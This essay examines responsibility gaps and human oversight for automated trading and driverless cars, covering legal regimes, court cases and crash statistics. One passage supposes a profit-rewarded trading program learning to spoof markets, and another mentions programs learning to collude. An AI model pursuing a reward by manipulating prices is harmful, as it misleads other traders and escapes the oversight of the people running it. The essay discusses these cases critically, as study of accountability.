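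The reply works less well if nobody had reason to suspect the danger, but some responsibility gaps close as people learn what machines can do. The first firm whose trading programs learned to collude might have had a good excuse. Economists have now published simulations of such collusion, so a firm that trains these programs today has a much weaker excuse.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail separately. The examples in the table apply their definitions to trading and driving.

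| Gap | What is missing | Trading example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Several firms' programs learn to collude, and nobody intended or expected it | A car's software misreads a rare scene that no individual could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A fund manager cannot tell a client why a neural network sold the client's shares | An engineer cannot tell an injured cyclist why the car did not brake |
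| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A regulator cannot explain a crash to parliament because firms keep their algorithms secret | A city cannot explain why robotaxis blocked an ambulance because the operator has the data |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | A developer tests only whether a strategy makes money and leaves manipulation to the compliance department | An engineer makes the ride smoother by reducing false braking and does not ask what this does to pedestrians |

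Responsibility gaps can also arise with machines that do not learn. Knight Capital's router did not learn, but responsibility for it was spread among the technicians and managers involved in years of small changes. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, which existed before computers.

The gaps need different remedies. Training may help an engineer who does not know that pedestrian safety is part of the job, but it will not help much if the engineer knows and is afraid to delay a launch. In that case, the company has to protect people who object. Explainable AI, which aims to show how a program turns inputs into outputs, mainly helps with moral accountability. It does not guarantee that anyone could have prevented the harm, because it may only allow a few experts to reconstruct the decision weeks later.

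Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly escape blame, they will take less care. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### Is the gap real, and is it a problem?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some harms but deny that this is a serious problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. They argue that blameless harms from machines can be acceptable too if the technology reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and meets a failure limit set "as low as technologically feasible".

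Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that this leaves the hardest question open. Engineers have long-established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but those for learning machines are still disputed. If engineers decide what is feasible, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, while the public reasonably disagrees. Courts faced this problem in medicine, where they used to rely almost entirely on doctors' opinions of what counted as negligent. They have moved away from this, partly because professional opinion can be too conservative or can protect the profession. Simpson and Müller seem right that a death without a culprit is sometimes just an accident, but someone other than the manufacturer should set the standard for judging which deaths are accidents.

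Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. He rejects the premise that all responsibility requires foresight and control. Responsibility, he argues, includes more than blame, and people can demand an explanation or a change of behaviour even if nobody deserves punishment. This view works well for a company that did nothing wrong but can still apologise, explain and update its cars, though it will not satisfy a family who believe that somebody ought to be punished.

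John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. He suggests that when every option is tragic, letting a machine decide can spare people a moral burden. This argument seems weak when applied to car manufacturers, which have months to choose a car's settings and ought to bear that burden.

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated car acts in a limited sense, but only in collaboration with people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it. Similarly, if an adult and a child rob a bank together under the adult's direction, the adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm would identify the responsible person by asking who supervises the machine, whose preferences it follows, who can stop it and who understands how it works.

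For driver assistance, the answers to Nyholm's questions point largely to the driver, though the manufacturer understands the system better. For a driverless taxi or a trading program, they point to the company. The questions are a sensible way to start an investigation, but they do not solve the problem of many hands, because a company may employ thousands of people who are each the answer to only one question.

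### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This person, usually the nearest human operator, takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

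One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when conditions were confusing. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed that arrangement.

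In 2022, the American road safety regulator examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, the system had given up control less than one second before impact. A record of who was in control at the moment of impact would name the driver, who had no time to act after the system gave up control. American crash-reporting rules avoid this by covering any crash in which driver assistance was in use during the 30 seconds before impact.

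The Tempe operator is only a partial example, because she had time to brake and chose to look away. A clearer example would be a trader who has to approve a program's orders every half second and is then fired over a bad one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the tracing condition as a protection against both errors. It rules out blaming people who lacked a fair chance to avoid the harm, and it requires that somebody had that chance.

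### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to keep the person in the driver's seat from being blamed for failures of a system they had little control over. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

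The person who could take over is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge this person with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and make sure children wear seat belts. If the car issues a take-over request and the user does not respond in the time allowed, the user loses this protection.

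If the company's car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the software or compensate people, or withdraw the authorisation. These measures suit a fleet better than a traffic ticket, because the same fault may affect every car. The company is not charged with careless driving, because it does not automatically take on the driver's criminal liability. Criminal law still applies to a company that hides or falsifies safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Certain individuals in the company can also be prosecuted.

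Victims do not have to wait for any of this, because under a 2018 law the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. This helps with accountability because engineers may speak more openly to an investigator who is not trying to prosecute them.

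The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so its rules have not yet been tested in practice. The Act also leaves drivers fully responsible when they use driver assistance, however well the system steers. For this reason, it makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

### The Tesla verdict

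An American jury faced that problem in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

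McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that a distracted driver was to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have blocked its use on roads it was not designed for.

The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

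In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber and other business groups had asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, saying it would require manufacturers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla. If the court keeps the verdict, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation counts.

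The jury's division of responsibility seems broadly fair, whatever happens on appeal. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road, and Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked and how long it let drivers look away. Tesla's 33% share is a judgement rather than a measurement, but splitting responsibility avoids placing either all of the blame or none of it on the driver. However, the verdict holds Tesla responsible only as a company, so it does not show which people there understood the danger.

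### Named managers at trading firms

British financial law goes further in identifying the people responsible. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but must prove that the manager did not take the steps a reasonable person in that position would have taken.

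Banks must identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. They must also certify every year that staff who approve trading algorithms, approve material changes to them or monitor them are fit for the job.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly. The case did not involve trading, but the reasoning would apply to a manager who bought an algorithm without checking it. Such cases are rare, and regulators penalised only the firms in the Knight and Citigroup cases.

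CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* also notes that a trading firm using a supplier's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the trading rules. Regulators therefore know whom to penalise, but the supplier may still be the only one who understands the algorithm. According to the law firm Linklaters, the same guidance partly addresses this by expecting compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

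Hall's view that managers are responsible for choosing a complex network over a simpler one fits this approach well. If a manager says, "I could not have known what the network would do," a regulator can ask why the manager approved it.

### Proving intent when a program manipulates prices

Some offences depend on what a person intended, which is a problem when a program chooses the orders. Under American law, for example, only intent separates spoofing from legitimate high-frequency trading, in which firms also cancel most of their orders.

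If a person designed the scheme, prosecutors can look for evidence of intent in the design. In 2015, a jury in Chicago convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial for spoofing. His programs placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders to act as decoys. Although the programs acted in milliseconds, Coscia had formed his intent well before, when he gave those instructions.

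Prosecutors had less success with Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Navinder Sarao. In 2019, a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, and the jury could not agree on the other charges, which prosecutors then dropped. Writing a tool that someone else misuses is weaker evidence of intent than ordering the tool in order to misuse it.

A program that learns to spoof could leave no such evidence. Suppose a firm rewards a program only for profit, and the program learns to move prices in its favour by placing large orders and later cancelling them. The trading pattern might look exactly like Coscia's, but nobody would have written an email or instruction about decoys. At first, nobody at the firm would have intended to mislead anyone. That defence weakens once the firm's surveillance system raises an alert. If staff see the pattern and let the program continue, prosecutors can argue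 that they knew about the manipulation and accepted it.

EU and British market abuse rules avoid much of this difficulty because regulators can penalise orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Criminal cases generally still require proof of a person's state of mind. This division seems right for learning programs. A firm should lose its profits and pay a fine if its program misleads the market, even by accident, but prison should depend on what somebody knew or intended. Regulators could end up punishing a firm for ordinary cancellations that happened to mislead other traders, so they need to compare its orders with those of honest market makers first.

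### Does the EU's human oversight duty apply?

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
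- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so limits, monitoring and a stop function could be enough for a very fast system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

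The duty does not directly cover trading algorithms or cars. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* shows that the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Linklaters reports that ESMA does not regard AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk either. Trading firms' main duties therefore come from RTS 6, which is more specific than Article 14 about limits and kill switches.

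AI used as a safety component in a car can count as high-risk, but the Act leaves most of its regulation to vehicle law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to such products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The high-risk requirements affect cars indirectly, because the European Commission's *Article 109* requires future technical rules for vehicle approval to take them "into account", which leaves the Commission free to adapt the requirements.

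The European Union has also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The provision on future vehicle rules has applied since 27 July 2026.

Leaving cars and trading to specialised law is defensible, because a general duty to provide a "stop" function would not settle whether stopping a car on a motorway is safe or what a trading firm should do with ten million unwanted shares. But the AI Act is not proof that European law keeps these systems under human oversight.

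### Compensation and understanding

Assigning liability by law can guarantee that somebody pays, but not that anyone has the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Some rules come closer to ensuring that understanding than others.

| Legal rule | Who pays or answers | Whether somebody must understand the system |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (Britain) | The car's insurer | No |
| Product liability (EU) | Usually the manufacturer | No, because a defect is enough |
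| Market abuse fines (EU and Britain) | The firm or trader | No, because a misleading effect can be enough |
| Authorisation of self-driving cars (Britain) | The authorised company | Partly, because the company must show that the car is safe |
| Senior managers regime (Britain) | A named manager, as well as the firm | Usually, because not finding out can be a failure to take reasonable steps |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows some compensation without tracing. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. This closes much of the compensation gap for a pedestrian injured by a car. However, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those a faulty trading program causes an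 investor.

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, which may lead them to appoint people who understand their systems. The strength of this incentive depends on how much they would have to pay. Suppose a software correction costs £3 million and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths, and the company pays £10 million in compensation for each death. The correction would save the company only £2 million, so a company that considers only its own costs will not make it. Punitive damages can make the correction worthwhile. In the Tesla case, they raised the company's bill to about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. At that ratio, the correction would save £11.4 million.

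Even then, a company can treat the payment as a business cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that rich companies may easily afford to pay, and that liability law usually ignores risky behaviour until it causes provable harm. They conclude that society also needs to build habits of responsibility among designers, managers and users, as aviation has done with safety.

The senior managers regime comes closest to satisfying the tracing condition because it gives a named person a duty before anything goes wrong. Still, Knight's annual certificate showed that a signature does not prove that the signer understands the system. Regulators could check for that understanding by asking the manager, before a new algorithm or driving system goes into use, what would make it fail and who could stop it. If the manager has to pass the question to an engineer who does not expect to be held responsible for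 the result, the manager can be punished for a failure, but nobody yet has meaningful human control.

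## Arguments for and against a human in the loop

The law can hold someone responsible after a fast machine does harm, but many people would rather have a human approve its decisions beforehand. Humans are too slow to approve individual high-frequency orders or automatic braking decisions, so requiring a human in the loop would mean slowing these machines down, restricting them or giving them up. Opponents argue that human approval would add little and might do harm.

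### Situations nobody planned for

People can often make sense of events they have never seen before. In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020) contrasts this with learning algorithms, which find statistical patterns in past data and may react unpredictably in "edge cases", rare situations their training did not cover. A trader who hears that an exchange's data centre is on fire can work out that its prices are probably wrong, even if no program has been trained on data from such a fire.

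Some evidence supports this confidence in people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores the risk to children in calls to a welfare hotline, and staff decide which calls to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a fault produced wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. But the staff had time to read each case and information that the software lacked. When people have no time to intervene, their flexibility can help only afterwards, for example when they decide whether to restart a trading program or where a stopped car should go.

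People also make mistakes when they have time. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the corrected software, though Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 of the cars in November.

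Unforeseen situations are a good reason to keep people available, but people need time and a clear view of the scene to do better than the machine. In Austin in January, a remote assistant gave an automated car the wrong answer about a stopped school bus. Stopped school buses are foreseeable, yet engineers' first attempt to handle them also failed.

### Decisions that people should make themselves

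Some arguments for a human in the loop would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person. One is that people should not let a weapon decide to kill, because a machine cannot understand what a death means. Some critics extend this argument to any choice that puts lives at risk.

The objection is much weaker for an automatic brake than for a weapon, because the brake acts to avoid hitting anyone, while the weapon selects a person to kill. A human driver with half a second to react does not reflect on the value of life either. The serious moral choice comes earlier, when engineers and regulators weigh danger to pedestrians against passengers' time. The objection therefore gives them a strong reason to make that choice knowingly rather than let it emerge unnoticed from a neural network's training.

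People harmed by a decision also have a claim to question someone about it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that automated decisions can threaten due process, because the people affected may get no notice and no real chance to challenge them. Someone who loses a welfare payment can ask an official to reconsider, but a pedestrian about to be hit by an automated car has no time to appeal, so any explanation has to come after the collision.

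The person nearest to the machine is often the wrong one to answer for its decisions. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use such a system. In this case, having humans in the loop made it easier for the people with the most control to avoid questions. Requiring the company to keep records and explain its choices would help an injured pedestrian more than having an employee press "approve".

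### Slowing down or doing without

If a system is too fast for anyone to supervise, perhaps nobody should use it at that speed. Allen defends a version of this position for finance. Financial crises harm people other than traders by increasing unemployment, poverty and crime, and by causing premature deaths. Allen compares the public to bystanders on a road with driverless cars, and argues that regulators should err on the side of preventing such harm even when nobody can estimate how likely it is.

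Allen proposes that regulators oversee how firms develop algorithms, rather than ask firms to prove that an algorithm is safe, which is probably impossible. Regulators could also require approval before use, provisions for unlikely but disastrous events, and circuit breakers in self-executing contracts. Allen leaves the benefits of financial technology largely to other writers, so the article argues for caution without showing how much is justified.

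Delaying automated cars can also lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting until they are much safer. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country, and automated cars that are 10% safer could do a quarter of the driving. Each year of waiting would then lead to 250 more deaths. This argument depends on crash-rate evidence that the cars really are safer.

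A lower speed limit gives everybody more time to react and makes collisions less deadly, while delaying an automatic brake only makes a collision more likely. Lower speeds and narrower operating conditions are therefore better ways to make driving more cautious than requiring a person to approve the braking.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of crashes between driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compared their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and counted every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

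| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including those not listed | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

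Chance could not plausibly explain these differences. If we treat the human rate as exact, the counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the overall reduction. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, when human drivers would have had about 58. That is a 95% reduction, with a wider interval of roughly 85% to 99% because there were so few crashes.

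Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent check matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurers' research group IIHS, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each incident description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. A confidence interval for the reduction, calculated in the same way, runs from about 59% to 75%.

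The result also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A car's software has much more control over whether the car hits the one in front than over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure, but its results for all reportable crashes are less consistent across cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap probably comes from which human drivers the cars were compared with. IIHS used the rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts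 where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's method compares more similar driving but depends more on the company's modelling.

### What the crash rates leave open

Both comparisons exclude freeways. Auto Service World also reports that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also 82% rarer in Waymo's data, and airbags in Waymo's cars open whether or not anyone is inside.

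The human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver in these places, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, came closer to testing this by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

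Professional drivers may be a harder standard to beat. Miller (2026) quotes a report by Impact NYC which found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Miller rejects this finding. With only about three serious crashes in Waymo's data, a small difference in how researchers define "serious" could greatly change the comparison. Waymo says no public data cover the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so a fair comparison will need better records.

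The results are also weak evidence about other companies. Most do not disclose how far their cars drive (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to the regulator. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's low rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a company could have a favourable mix and still crash too often.

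Fatal crashes are the hardest case. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about 2.7 deaths. The probability of getting through that distance with none, by luck alone, is

e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

So even a fleet that had killed nobody would not quite meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. If the cars were 20% safer than people, it would take more than ten billion miles to show it reliably. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths, and points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Fewer serious injuries are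 also a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Still, a rare software fault could cause deaths that neither the simulations nor the injury figures would predict.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that a car can drive more safely on city streets than the average person does, without a human in the loop for its braking and steering. The studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, so they do not test whether the same cars would be even safer with a supervisor on board, which is a question for the research on supervision.

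### When human approval makes decisions worse

Green's review covers 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result, which is close to having a human in the loop. Green concludes that the large majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide this oversight reliably.

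People sometimes reject good advice from software. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so kept more people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People can also accept bad advice, as when police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Explaining the software's recommendations does not reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

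Most of these people had minutes or days to decide, so the studies do not directly measure how well people supervise a trading program or a car, though having less time is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement. The more important limit is that many of the studies concern routine predictions. The argument for having a person at a trading firm is that they may stop rare and extreme errors, such as an order for $444 billion, even if they judge ordinary orders poorly. Such errors are easier to recognise if the screen shows them clearly.

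### False security and institutional oversight

Green's second criticism is that requiring human oversight can make people less careful about the machine. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score is useless if it cannot change any decision, and if it can, it needs to be accurate even when a judge makes the final decision.

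A regulator that would reject a poorly tested driving system might approve it if a driver had to supervise it, although the driver would probably miss the failures that matter most. If the car then crashed, the driver would be the easiest person to blame.

Green proposes moving the main human decision to an earlier stage. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires discretion, meaning judgement about an individual case that no rule could settle beforehand.

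| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green bases this proposal on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018.

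Green wrote about governments, but the table also applies to fast machines. Braking for a pedestrian requires little discretion, so a well-tested car should do it alone. People should decide whether to keep a robotaxi fleet running during a power cut, because that requires judgment about passengers, ambulances and uncertain forecasts.

The proposal's weak point is that Green demands evidence that human oversight works but offers little that democratic review would work better. Councillors, like operators, can approve a system they do not understand, and Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively is still an open problem. Trading firms would also refuse to publish their strategies, so a regulator would have to review them in private. But reviewers have time to ask questions and can refuse permission, which an operator with half a second cannot usefully do.

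### Complacency and the dangerous middle

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that automation complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that training does not eliminate it. People are worse at noticing failures in a machine that seldom fails, so the greatest danger comes from a machine that is reliable enough for people to trust but not to run unsupervised.

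People stay alert when a machine is clearly fallible, and they can use it as a second opinion. If the machine is far better than people, a supervisor's lapses hardly matter, as with an automatic gearbox, which nobody watches for mistakes. Between these extremes, a company can wait until the machine improves, or divide the task so that the machine works alone on the parts it does extremely well and people have real work on the rest.

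By this reasoning, driver assistance is the worst case for human supervision, because it can drive for hours without a mistake and still need someone to catch the next one. Waymo's cars may be past that stage on ordinary city streets, where a bored supervisor in every car would probably add little. In high-frequency trading, the useful division of work is for automatic limits to stop a program and a person to decide whether it may restart.

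Managers can reduce complacency. Airports insert false images of weapons into luggage scans so that screeners have something to find. A trading firm could similarly test its staff with simulated alerts. This would work less well in a car, because a staged emergency could cause a real one.

Leaving a machine unwatched because it is far better than people also carries a risk. Waymo's fleet had a low crash rate but still blocked San Francisco's streets during the power cut. Each car can be safer than a human driver while the fleet creates a problem that no single car detects. Somebody still has to watch for such problems, but that means monitoring a city over several minutes, which people can do much better than catching a car's split-second mistakes.

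### Does fast trading help other investors?

Trading has no figure comparable to Waymo's 82%. Researchers can count injuries in driving, but in trading a price that is worse for the buyer is better for the seller, so they have to measure costs separately for different groups of investors.

Automation seems to have made ordinary trading cheaper. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in 2003, a few shares at a time, which let Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market. They found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares and made quoted prices more informative. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work and reports that trading algorithms can correct wrong prices and make it easier to trade, but can also cause price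 spikes and crashes. Some experiments also suggest that the algorithms profit at the expense of human traders.

Fast trading may help small investors and harm large ones. In 2012, Canadian regulators began charging for each message traders sent, which made high-frequency trading more expensive. Robert Korajczyk and Dermot Murphy found that spreads then widened, so small trades cost more. But large institutions moved prices less when they traded, which made some of their big orders cheaper. Fast firms seem to compete hard to sell 100 shares, but they also detect a pension fund's large purchase and buy ahead of it.

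These results conflict less with Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of the cost of races than they first appear to. Replacing human dealers with computers saved investors money, but making the computers a few microseconds faster may not save them more. The averages also leave out rare disasters. A study of several quiet months can show that fast trading lowers costs, but not whether it makes a crash worse, just as 50 million miles of driving provide little evidence about deaths.

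### Why roads and markets may need different answers

Speed is useful for different reasons in driving and trading. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops 18 metres sooner than one with a surprised driver, which benefits a pedestrian in front of it however quickly other cars react. A trading firm gains from being a microsecond faster mainly because its rivals are slower. Some speed in trading also helps others, since a firm that can update its prices quickly can offer better ones, but few investors would notice if every firm took a millisecond longer.

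Harm is also easier to undo in trading. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, and a court can order a firm to repay money, but nobody can reverse a death. This is a reason for lower speeds, and for more testing and a higher standard before anyone puts a car on the road. It also seems to be a reason for stricter human control of cars, but because a death is irreversible, it matters most that the car brakes in time, and waiting for human approval would prevent that.

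Differences in consent support the same conclusion. A professional investor has chosen to trade and can leave the market, but a child crossing the street has not agreed to share it with a test vehicle. A company therefore needs public permission to create that risk, as Green's proposal would require, and a supervisor it hires does not give that permission on the child's behalf. The contrast with markets is clear for a single bad order but weaker in a financial crisis, when people who have never bought a share can lose their jobs.

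Slowing decisions down does less harm in markets than in emergency braking, but a delay long enough to end the speed races between trading firms would still be far too short for a person to approve each order.

### Where human control may be out of reach

*The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, by Albrecht, Braun and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, argues that meaningful human control is unattainable in some settings. They say an operator must take a significant part in the machine's decisions and have the expertise to assess them. This is very difficult with an underwater vehicle because water absorbs radio signals, cables limit how far the vehicle can go, and sound travels through water at only about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is six kilometres away, a question and its answer take eight seconds to travel, not counting the time needed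 to think about the reply.

Better communication would solve only part of the problem. People use highly autonomous machines because they are faster, more accurate or able to work where humans cannot. Most of that advantage disappears if an operator properly assesses every decision, but approvals given quickly to keep up are meaningless. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy.

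They would still allow some uses of such machines. They regard close human control as the only solution so far to responsibility gaps, so where society cannot accept a gap, as with weapons, they would let AI only support human decisions. Where a machine is demonstrably safe and raises no special ethical concern, they think other forms of governance can replace human control. They give self-driving cars as an example, provided somebody can show that the cars are safe enough.

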